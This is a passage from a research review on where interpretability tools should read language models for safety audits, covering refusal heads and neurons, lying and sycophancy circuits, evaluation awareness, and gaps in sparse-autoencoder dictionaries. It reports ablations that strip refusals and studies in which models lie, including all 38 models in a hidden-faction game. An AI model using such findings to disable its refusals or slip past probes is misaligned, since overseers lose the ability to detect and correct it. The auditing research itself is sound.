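where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they can choose. When λ is small, the formula discounts directions along which activations vary widely anyway, which makes for a good detector. When λ is very large, the discount vanishes and w points along Δμ. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, steering favoured directions closer to Δμ than probing did. This makes sense, because a detector can gain from a direction that merely helps to cancel noise, but pushing the model along that direction does little for the property itself. A failed attempt to steer with a good probe may therefore mean that the researcher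 picked the wrong direction, even at the right depth.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) found the same ordering in a similar sweep with ablation, on an artificial task where models had to track nested brackets. Removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7 in a small Pythia model (layers 0 to 11) and at layer 19 in Mamba, which isn't a transformer (layers 0 to 23). By Mamba's last layer the damage had fallen by more than 98%, although the probe was 99% accurate there.

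### Emotion and refusal

For emotion, the best reading depth varies more between models than the best steering depth. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) examined three models that accept text, sound and images. Probes worked best at relative depths of 0.29, 0.81 and 1.00, and steering at 0.48, 0.54 and 0.74, a band the paper calls an architectural invariant.

Its headline figure, that steering in the right place is about 26 times stronger than steering where the probe works best, compares steering at four layers with steering at one. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, adding a direction for joy at four layers raised a separate classifier's probability of joy by 0.55. Adding it only at layer 27, where the probe works best, raised that probability by 0.02, which was no better than adding a random direction. Adding it only at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, so the gap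 between single layers is still large, at about sevenfold.

The evidence for the invariant band is weaker. In one of the three models, MiniCPM-o-4.5, steering four layers towards joy had no detectable effect, so that model's 0.54 may just be the highest point of a nearly flat curve. Three models is also a small sample for a claim about architectures in general.

Wang and colleagues do offer an explanation for why late steering fails in Qwen. They applied the final scoring matrix at each layer and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 likeliest next tokens at layer 23. Steering worked best a few layers earlier, when the model had worked out the emotion but not yet settled on a word. They turned this into a rule, in which the steering effect at layer n is proportional to

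max(0, probe accuracy at n − θ) × max(0, layers left after n − τ).

They fitted θ and τ separately for each model. The rule's predicted layer was correct for Qwen, off by one for Phi-4-Multimodal and off by nine for MiniCPM. Because each model had two adjustable parameters and only one peak to predict, the close predictions for Qwen and Phi-4-Multimodal are weak evidence for the rule, and the nine-layer error for MiniCPM counts against it.

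Of the properties researchers have tested causally across layers, refusal bears most directly on safety. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) took a refusal direction from each layer of four models and ablated it to find which one best suppressed refusals while keeping the text coherent. The best directions from the end of the prompt came from layers at relative depths of 0.47 to 0.63, while the best from the model's written reasoning came from deeper layers in every model, at 0.64 to 0.79. Treating a single layer as the "refusal layer" would therefore be misleading for these models.

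The next table puts the sweeps side by side. Its last row comes from research on editing facts.

| Property | Models | Best depth for reading | Shape of the reading curve | Best depth for changing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | 35 open models, up to 14B | Median 0.46, but anywhere from the first layers to the last | Peaked, with most layers near chance | One layer had almost no effect; three layers between 0.13 and 0.47 had a large one |
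| Evaluation awareness | Six open models, 7B to 49B | Differs by model; earliest layers in Nemotron | Uneven, with some layers below chance | Differs by model; a narrow band in Qwen3-8B |
| Truthfulness of an answer | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 to 0.50 | Nearly flat from 0.375 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Sentiment | Same three | 0.44 to 0.56 | Nearly flat from 0.375 | 0.50 to 0.875 |
| Whether the model can answer a question | Same three | 0.50 to 0.875 | Nearly flat from 0.375 | Not swept |
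| Emotion | Three multimodal models | 0.29, 0.81 and 1.00 | Rises with depth in Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| Refusal | Four reasoning models, 7B to 21B | Layers chosen by causal test only | – | 0.47 to 0.79 |
| Stored facts | GPT-J, 6B | Differs by fact | – | Almost any layer but the last |

None of these sweeps covers the properties auditors most want measured, such as persona traits, planted triggers, a model's judgement that a request is harmful, or the broad misalignment that can follow training on a narrow bad habit. Of the properties they do cover, truthfulness is the closest to lying, but the truthfulness probes classified answers that researchers had supplied. A model that chooses to say something it represents as false may leave a different trace at a different depth.

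### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers who study factual knowledge met the gap between locating and changing several years ago. Causal tracing, a form of patching, seemed to show where a model stores a fact:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which in one example is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that the probability falls to 0.001.
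3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at one location, and see how much of the lost probability comes back.

The last step usually restores a few neighbouring layers together. Researchers had earlier found the largest effects in early-to-middle MLP blocks and developed ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such block. ROME worked well, and people took its success as confirmation that the facts were in those blocks.

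*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME edits a fact most successfully at the layers where causal tracing locates it, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. At layer 6, the default choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

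ROME succeeded at rates above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so nearly all the variation may come from that one layer, leaving tracing little to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

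They suggest this explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. They think tracing still shows where a model carries a fact, while editing shows where someone can most easily change what the model says.

Later research has mostly agreed, but *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the result depends on how the fact is located. The components that are easiest to find tend to be those that put a fact into the required answer format, and edits to them can fail when the question takes another form. Edits to the components that retrieve the fact held up better. This is a small example of the streetlight effect, since the easiest components to find were the wrong ones to edit.

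*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Three ways of locating facts agreed closely. In one model, LLaDA, they also matched the best layers to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between tracing and edit success. But the paper reports that this relationship depends on the model, and therefore selects editing layers by measuring edits directly. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) likewise starts from the finding that existing methods fail to pick the best layer, and examines whether a fixed layer can work nearly as well as a separate search for each fact.

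These studies share a problem, which is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing two methods of locating it can show only that they agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that make models forget information, avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store the information before the model is trained on it.

The same caution applies to steering. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, optimised edits to attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness. These edits made the model about as truthful as retraining would, but edits optimised the same way at randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. If this also holds for layers, the last column of the table shows where steering can change behaviour, but the model may normally make the decision elsewhere.

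### Do the favoured depths match?

Most single-layer tools that publishers and developers have built read a model between one half and two thirds of the way through its layers. That range works well for reading truthfulness and sentiment. At a depth of 0.625, Sadeghi and Becker's probes were within 0.012 AUROC of their best in all three models. But AUROC varied little across most depths past 0.375, so the sweeps give no particular reason to prefer two thirds.

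Anthropic uses verbalizers to detect evaluation awareness between one half and two thirds of the way through a model, but only eight of the 36 variants tested by Nayan and colleagues peak in that range. Some of the other peaks are probably noise, and a stronger probe might have read the signal at almost any depth. Still, the results don't single out the range Anthropic uses.

The best depth for intervening depends more on the property than the best depth for reading does. The favoured range suits emotion and partly suits refusal, though directions derived from written reasoning worked best at or beyond the deep end of that range. The range is poorly suited to testing whether truthfulness matters to a model's answers. Someone who steered at a depth of 0.625 would see at most a fifth of the effect available at earlier layers, and could wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses information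 about truthfulness.

Sweeps also cover some depths better than others. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths, six of them between 0.31 and 0.63 of the way through the model and none in the first or last eighth. Heidari and colleagues steered Olmo3-32B only between about one third and two thirds of the way through. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) ablated directions linked to political refusals in four models, sampling 6 to 12 evenly spaced layers in each. Gaps of several layers matter because an effect can collapse within three layers, as the truthfulness effect did in Gemma.

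The most conspicuous gap in coverage is the first fifth of the model. Ten of the peaks for evaluation awareness are there, along with Nemotron's readable signal, but the shallowest of Google's four favoured depths is 0.25 of the way through the model. An early signal may be less valuable than its AUROC suggests, because the first layers still hold mostly the words themselves. A probe there could be picking up the phrasing of benchmark questions, and Nayan and colleagues found that much of what looked like awareness was sensitivity to format. Auditors would still have to read the early layers to find out whether they hold anything more useful.

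All the probe sweeps in the table also look for a property only along a straight line in the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes cases in which a small neural network can read a concept from a layer but a linear probe can't, and steering with the difference between two averages fails too. A linear sweep would show nothing at that depth, just as if the concept were absent, and the "best layer" it reports would be the first one where the model represents the concept in a form the probe can read. More flexible probes would find more, but their results are harder to interpret, because a powerful enough probe may work out the property itself even where the model has not.

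## Which components and token positions carry safety-relevant computation?

The layer sweeps varied depth, but nearly all read the residual stream, at one token or averaged over many. They therefore don't show which attention heads, neurons or experts produce a signal, or which tokens carry it. Researchers have traced refusal and lying to particular heads, neurons and tokens, and some of the effects are large, but they often disagree about which heads or neurons matter, even within the same model.

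### The two halves of an attention head

An attention head decides where to look and what to copy, and Ferrando and colleagues give each half its own matrix. Take a head working at position i, and write xᵢ for the residual-stream vector there and xⱼ for the vector at the same or an earlier position j. Leaving out some scaling,

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ C xⱼ

The matrix A determines which positions the head attends to. It gives every position j a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The matrix C determines what the head copies from each position.

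A residual-stream reading at position i does not include the attention weights. If a head brings the last token a signal that a topic is forbidden, that signal might come from the user's request or from the developer's instructions at the top of the conversation. The residual stream at the last token could look much the same in both cases.

### Refusal heads

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of disabling a single attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with 1,024 heads. Disabling the most important head for each request, about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the share of harmful requests that it answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna, which other developers trained from the same base model, the same procedure raised the share from 27% to 55%. Disabling one fixed head for a whole set of requests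 still raised the share in Llama-2 by about 60 percentage points.

In Llama-2, the effect came almost entirely from which tokens the heads attend to. Disrupting these attention patterns raised harmful answers by 63 to 68 points on average across two datasets, while weakening the heads' outputs raised them by 2 points at most. The two tests identified almost entirely different heads. A study that measured only the heads' outputs, across whole datasets, would have found hardly any safety heads in this model.

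Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, examined the same Llama-2 model and found that heads in layers 12 and 16 consistently ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts. Zhou and colleagues had found the most important head in layer 2, near the input. Huang and colleagues scored heads by how much their output at the last token lined up with the model's refusal direction, so their method favours heads that help produce the refusal over heads that detect harmful content.

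Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, identified detection heads and refusal heads and tested whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads. They used pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "bomb" and "model". Detection heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend more strongly to the harmful word. Refusal heads act later and push the reply towards a refusal. When the team swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts, the refusal heads' activity moved part of the way towards its level on the other prompt. In five of the six models, the swap closed 20 to 35% of the gap between the two levels in one direction and 39 to 71% in the other. In Llama 3 8B it closed only 0.7% and 18%, which the team attributes to a more diffuse pathway.

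Strengthening these heads, along with some neurons, raised the models' average share of safe responses under one automated attack from 43.2% to 69.7%, while performance on standard benchmarks fell by 1.7 percentage points. In Mistral 7B, the edit also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 31.6% to 48.3%, so the components do not respond only to danger.

How few heads matter depends partly on the study:

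- *ASGuard* applied the method from Zhou and colleagues and found important heads dispersed across early and late layers. *ASGuard* (2025) describes this as a model-wide pattern instead of a single location.
- *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers of a reasoning model. These heads attend to the section reserved for written reasoning, even when it is empty.
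- *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small fraction of heads that work against refusal.
- *First Token Matters* (2026) selected 200 safety heads per model, which is about a fifth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The number was the researchers' choice, so it says little about how many heads the model needs.

Training can also change which attention heads carry safety-relevant computation. Huang and colleagues developed a training method that randomly switches off heads so that the model can't rely on just a few. After this training, refusal depended on many more heads. An auditor therefore can't assume that a map of a model's important heads still applies after further training.

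Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna share many of their safety heads, so the locations of these heads do seem to carry over partly from one model to another. Zhou and colleagues also gave an aligned model the attention weights of its base model, which had no safety training, and it stayed nearly as safe. Safety training may therefore work largely by changing how the rest of the model uses existing heads. If so, comparing the heads before and after safety training might reveal little change in the ones that refusal depends on.

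Researchers have studied attention heads relatively little. Zhou and colleagues complained in 2024 that safety research overlooked them, and *From Concepts to Components* (2025) says that studies tracing behaviour to components had focused mainly on neurons. Computing time may be one reason. Zhou and colleagues estimate that testing every head by generating full answers would take about 850 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, whereas their faster method took six hours.

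### Heads for lying and flattery

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in response to simple factual questions. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of lying to its ordinary error rate on such questions. They chose the heads using questions that the model almost always answered correctly when it was not told to lie. Switching off the same heads also reduced deception in longer conversations. *Representations in Motion* (2026) likewise finds that the heads with the largest effect on lying are concentrated in layers 13 to 15.

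A model that follows an instruction to lie may work differently from one that lies for its own advantage. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, created five situations in which a model benefits from lying but nobody asks it to, including a card game, used-car sales and a job negotiation. In each of four reasoning models, they could suppress deception by intervening on under 10% of the heads. They selected the heads in one situation, and the intervention still worked in the others, which is good evidence that the heads do more than handle the vocabulary of card games or cars. However, 10% of the heads in an 8B model is about 100, many more than Huan and colleagues needed.

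Studies of sycophancy show that residual-stream and head-level analyses can give different results. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that sycophancy could be read from the residual stream and the MLP blocks, but steering there often damaged the text, while steering attention heads gave more stable control. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three forms of sycophancy. The form with the most concentrated trace in the residual stream relied only on attention heads that the other forms also used. A concentrated signal in the residual stream therefore doesn't mean that a small, dedicated mechanism produced it.

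### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs built with transcoders treat the attention weights from the original run as fixed. For the prompt A B C A B, such a graph would show that the model output C because C appeared earlier. It would omit the information at C's position that B came just before, which is why the induction head attended to that position.

This omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts, according to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025). One example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with B, for 1945. The old graph linked the letter B in the list of options to the B in the answer, but it didn't show why the model picked that option.

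Their remedy uses the fact that a head's score is a product of two residual-stream vectors. If a dictionary rewrites the vector at position i as features with strengths fₚ and directions vₚ, and the vector at position j as features with strengths g_q and directions v_q, then

score(i, j) = Σₚ Σ_q fₚ g_q (vₚᵀ A v_q) + error terms

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. The researchers list the largest pairs and record how much each head contributed to each link in the graph. In the World War II example, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens for 1945. The team tested this by suppressing the feature there and adding it to other options, then checking whether the model's choice changed accordingly. The method did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the error terms hid the earlier steps.

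Another example bears more directly on honesty. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour in the question fits, and others attend to it if the colour doesn't. The model does not seem to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Feeding these heads "red" in place of "yellow" changed the model's answer from yes to no. A truthfulness probe on the residual stream might detect the result of this check, but it would not show the comparison.

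The method explains the score of only one position at a time, but softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to a position mainly because the alternatives scored lower. It also needs a dictionary for the residual stream at every layer. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads to change one simple completion. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. If so, studies that disable heads one at a time could miss important ones.

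A single head may not be the right unit to inspect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network similar to a transcoder on attention layers in an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, this network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that models spread some attention features across several heads. In another test, features that spanned two layers gave a simpler description than features confined to one. These results were early, and the team asked readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

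One head can also do several unrelated jobs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a Haiku head that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text, and found that it also joins the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. They noticed these extra jobs only when they looked at ordinary text. A "refusal head" is named for its behaviour on harmful prompts, so it could have other jobs too. Zhou and colleagues checked for this and found little loss on five standard benchmarks, but those would not reveal every job.

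Luger and colleagues say that no known method does for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP blocks. They also report that researchers have studied heads that regularly attend across long distances less than other heads. These heads may matter a good deal when auditing long agent transcripts, because they could carry instructions from the start of a conversation to an action thousands of tokens later.

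Google and others have published dictionaries for attention outputs, but these do not fill the gap. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) did use such dictionaries to correct an incomplete account of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. But they describe what an attention layer writes, and Jermyn and colleagues point out that they don't help explain why the heads attend where they do. In Llama-2, refusal depended on where the heads attended.

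### Neurons

An MLP neuron works at a single token position, so it can respond to danger elsewhere in the prompt only after an attention head has moved that information to the neuron's position. Even so, Chu and colleagues found that disabling the neurons most closely tied to refusal reduced the refusal heads' activity more than disabling the detection heads did.

The sets of neurons are small, but their sizes vary widely. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) says earlier studies located safety mechanisms in less than 1% of a model's parameters. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) ran the strictest search, on ten models that accept both text and images. It found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Disabling them reduced refusals by 9 to 33%, so the models still refused in most cases.

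Other studies fix the number of neurons in advance. *Tripwire* (2026) selects 2,500 per model, which would be about half a percent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. These are concentrated in the middle and upper layers, with almost none near the input. *Safety Kernel* (2026) selects 5,000 for each language. Because these counts are preset, they don't show how many neurons a model uses for safety. Researchers can still check the selection by comparing the chosen neurons with the same number of random ones. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), disabling the chosen neurons made the models much less safe, while disabling random ones had a negligible effect.

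*Who Transfers Safety?* also found fewer safety neurons in languages where the models were less safe, and concluded that this shortage is a main cause of the weaker safety. The evidence fits about as well with the weaker safety causing the shortage. The paper searched for neurons linked to safety violations, so it may have found fewer in a language because the model recognised fewer harmful requests there.

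*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* acknowledges that disabling a set of neurons may remove the model's usual wording of a refusal without removing the decision to refuse. The same search, applied to harmful images, also found at most nine neurons per model, in no consistent place, although it covered more components than the text search. An auditor who monitored only the text neurons would have little reason to expect them to react to a harmful image.

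Auditors can read neurons without training a tool, so difficulty of access can't explain why an audit would skip them. Some researchers now argue for going back to neurons.

### Experts and routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router multiplies each token's residual-stream vector by a matrix to give every expert a score. The k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The router therefore works much like a set of linear probes, one for each expert, except that its scores determine what the model computes next.

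The number of possible expert combinations differs enormously between models. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, uses two of eight experts for each token in each layer, so there are 28 possible pairs. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256, which allows about 400 trillion combinations per layer.

Safety behaviour seems to be concentrated in a few experts in some models and spread more widely in others. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared how often each expert ran on harmful and on harmless prompts. It used entropy to measure how widely the differences were spread across experts, with low entropy meaning that a few experts accounted for most of them. The entropy was 1.42 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 1.66 for the Allen Institute's OLMoE and 3.17 for Mixtral, counting only the top-scoring expert for each token and using no system prompt. The paper suggests that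 Mixtral's experts have to handle many kinds of input because they are few and large.

OLMoE and Mixtral had the same entropy, 3.15, with one system prompt when all the experts that ran were counted, although the paper describes Mixtral's as consistently higher. Only gpt-oss-20b had clearly concentrated differences in every setting.

A difference in routing also doesn't show that the experts involved cause a refusal, because harmful and harmless prompts may differ in other ways. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) notes that, according to Mixtral's developers, the model's routing often follows syntax more than subject matter. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the router might be responding to the grammar. Prompt pairs that differ by one word, like those Chu and colleagues used,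 would be a better test.

None of the dictionary releases in the earlier table covers routers or individual experts. This is not much of an obstacle to studying routing, because anyone who can run an open model can record its routing decisions without a dictionary. Interpreting the experts' activations is harder, because most experts process only a fraction of the tokens.

### Which token to read

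Audits often read the last token of the prompt, for good reasons. Attention heads can't use later tokens, so only the last position's vector can draw on the entire prompt. The model also uses that vector to choose the first token of its reply. And reading one token per prompt keeps the dataset small.

The alternative is to average over all the tokens, but this weakens any signal that is confined to a few of them. If a signal of strength s appears on m tokens out of T, its strength in the average is

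s × m / T

Averaging over a thousand tokens shrinks a signal that appears on only five of them to one two-hundredth of its strength. Recording the highest value instead, as Anthropic did with dictionary features when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview, avoids this dilution. However, it produces more false alarms on longer transcripts, because they have more tokens on which a feature might be active by chance.

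The end of the prompt is a sensible place to look for computation related to refusal. Chat templates put a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the model's reply. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that refusal features are most active on these tokens. The paper suggests that harmful words earlier in the prompt trigger the refusal signal, which then accumulates at the end.

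Huan and colleagues found that lying depends on the same few tokens. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia, the middle layers at the template tokens already favoured wrong answers such as Sydney and Melbourne. By blocking parts of the computation, they worked out a rough sequence:

1. Around layer 10, the template tokens collect information about the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
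2. Around layers 11 and 12, they collect the instruction to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token reads the combined result from the other template tokens and begins the lie.

The researchers did not find this pattern when the model told the truth. An auditor who examined only the user's tokens would miss where the model forms the lie, and one who examined only the last token in layers before 13 might miss it too.

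The end of the prompt is a much worse place to look when a model reasons at length before it answers. Merrill and Srivastava cut off each written chain of reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations from that point, and counted how many ended in deception. In some chains, the deceptive share jumped by more than 30 percentage points after a single sentence. On average, the first such jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. At typical chain lengths, that is very roughly 230 to 590 words after the end of the prompt.

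At the last prompt token, then, the model often could still have responded honestly or deceptively. A probe there might detect a tendency to deceive, but not a decision the model hadn't yet made. The share of deceptive chains with a jump that large ranged from 16% for gpt-oss-20b to 58% for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the rest, an auditor would have no single sentence to target.

Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to predict these jumps. Classifiers that relied on changes in attention transferred better to new situations than those that relied on wording, which transferred poorly. An auditor deciding which sentence to examine may therefore learn more from the attention weights than from the text.

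Diffusion language models fill in many positions over a series of steps, so an auditor has to choose which step to inspect as well as which layer, component and token. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) treats the first eight positions of the reply during the first eight steps as the most safety-sensitive region in two such models.

The table sets the evidence for each place beside the tools available for it.

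| Place | Evidence that it matters for safety | Tool coverage |
|---|---|---|
| What attention heads copy | Switching off 12 of 1,024 heads cut instructed lying to the ordinary error rate (Huan and colleagues) | Attention-output dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and a few other small models |
| Where attention heads look | One head changed harmful answers from 4% to 64% (Zhou and colleagues) | *HeadVis* covers all heads in Gemma 3 1B and some in Claude 3.5 Haiku; attention-output dictionaries don't help |
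| MLP neurons | Disabling about 0.01% of neurons cut refusals by 9 to 33% (*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*) | Readable in any open model; transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and some others |
| Experts and routers | Routing differs between harmful and harmless prompts, clearly concentrated only in gpt-oss-20b (*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*) | Router choices readable in any open model; no published dictionaries for routers or single experts |
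| Template tokens before the reply | Refusal features peak there, and instructed lies take shape there (Huan and colleagues) | Any probe or dictionary for the chosen layer |
| Tokens in written reasoning | Sharp turns towards deception come 57 to 67% of the way through, on average (Merrill and Srivastava) | Probes and dictionaries can read every token; verbalizers are too slow for long transcripts |

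## What do published dictionaries and small models leave out?

An auditor can read the right layer, component and token and still miss a problem because the dictionary has no feature for it. The auditor may also be studying the wrong model, since most published dictionaries are for small open models and some of the behaviour auditors fear may appear only in larger ones.

### The part that dictionaries don't rebuild

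A dictionary rewrites an activation x as x̂, a sum of a few features. What remains,

e = x − x̂,

is the reconstruction error. It belongs to no feature, so it never shows up when an auditor lists the active features on a token. The model's later layers still receive it, because they read x and have no access to x̂.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. A linear map from x predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, depending on the dictionary. They take this to mean that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. Larger dictionaries leave less error overall but do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict hardly shrank as dictionaries grew, so training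 larger ones may never remove it.

A concept missing from a dictionary is less likely to be in the unpredictable part of the dictionary's error than in the predictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on the unpredictable part, the features were harder to interpret, and they think this part contains fewer unlearned features. Both parts still affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

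Publishers usually report how much of the variance a dictionary explains. A dictionary that explains 80% could lack a direction an auditor needs, if that direction is small or rarely active. The figure is also a poor guide to how well the features account for behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* compared six dictionaries at one location in Gemma 3 1B on three simple tasks. The share of variance they left unexplained had almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of error in predicting the combined effect of several features.

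### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their dictionaries on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests, and some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. The final test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request to repeat harmful text in capitals. The team analyzed layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

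A plain linear probe on the residual stream scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features fitted them and did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but it did worse than the plain probe on the new kinds. Adjusting the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

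The team trained probes on x̂ instead of x to test whether the dictionary was losing information. This lowered AUROC by 0.002 on fresh prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on the new kinds, so testing the dictionary only on familiar kinds of prompts would have shown almost no loss.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably over-invested in dictionaries, and gave them lower priority in their own research. They did find dictionaries useful for exposing a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful and harmless examples very well because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this also helped the plain probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to dictionaries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a similar result from testing whether Gemma 2 models recognise answerable questions. Plain probes beat dictionary features on familiar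 kinds of question, and the features carried over inconsistently to new kinds.

Defenders of dictionaries replied that this was the wrong test. One commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that a probe is close to ideal when a researcher already has a human concept and clean labels for it. The dictionary may have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. The commenter suggested testing dictionaries on predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. Smith and colleagues had also considered that the model might not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, although that would make it surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

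Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader version of this argument. The studies with negative results used dictionaries to detect or steer with concepts named in advance. Dictionaries have done better when researchers wanted a list of candidate concepts, such as those that predict which news headlines people click on. Another commenter thought interpretability was most valuable where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For instance, it might be hard to build examples that separate a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it expects a person to believe.

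This is a reasonable defence, and it suits auditing because auditors often don't know what they are looking for. Anthropic's researchers might never have thought to look for internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet without a dictionary. But an unexpected concept can appear in the list only if the dictionary has a feature for it, which depends heavily on the text used to train the dictionary.

### The same model, different training text

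Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries on the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, one using the Pile, a collection of general text, and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction from each dictionary's features.

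The general-text dictionary needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. In a test with 100 harmful instructions, removing the best chat feature's direction from the model suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The nearest equivalent in the general-text dictionary was coarser and often responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", while the chat feature responded mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal.

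The usual quality scores barely reflected the general-text dictionary's lack of a clean feature for refusal. On chat text, it explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary. On the standard measure of how well a dictionary preserves a model's predictions, it scored 95% and the chat dictionary scored 96%.

The training text even mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data captured refusal better than one trained on the chat model with general text. The experiment used one tiny model and one dictionary per combination, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the DeepMind results point the same way. Google's original dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were trained only on general text formatted as user prompts, and Smith and colleagues improved them by adding chat data. Google later trained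 the chat dictionaries for Gemma Scope 2 the same way.

Chat data solves the problem for refusal because it contains many refusals, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a flaw that appears only in unusual text. In Anthropic's test with AI agents and a planted flaw, for example, the agents succeeded only when the dictionary's training data included the invented documents.

Chance also affects which features a published dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. A concept missing from a published dictionary might therefore appear in one trained from different starting weights, but an auditor would have to train that second dictionary to find out.

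### Features labelled "deception" during actual lies

Language models write most feature labels after reading texts that activate the feature. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labeled as related to deception activate when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. In the prompt, the model is the secret leader of one faction, and in the sixth round the other players demand to know its side. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. There is a rule against lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

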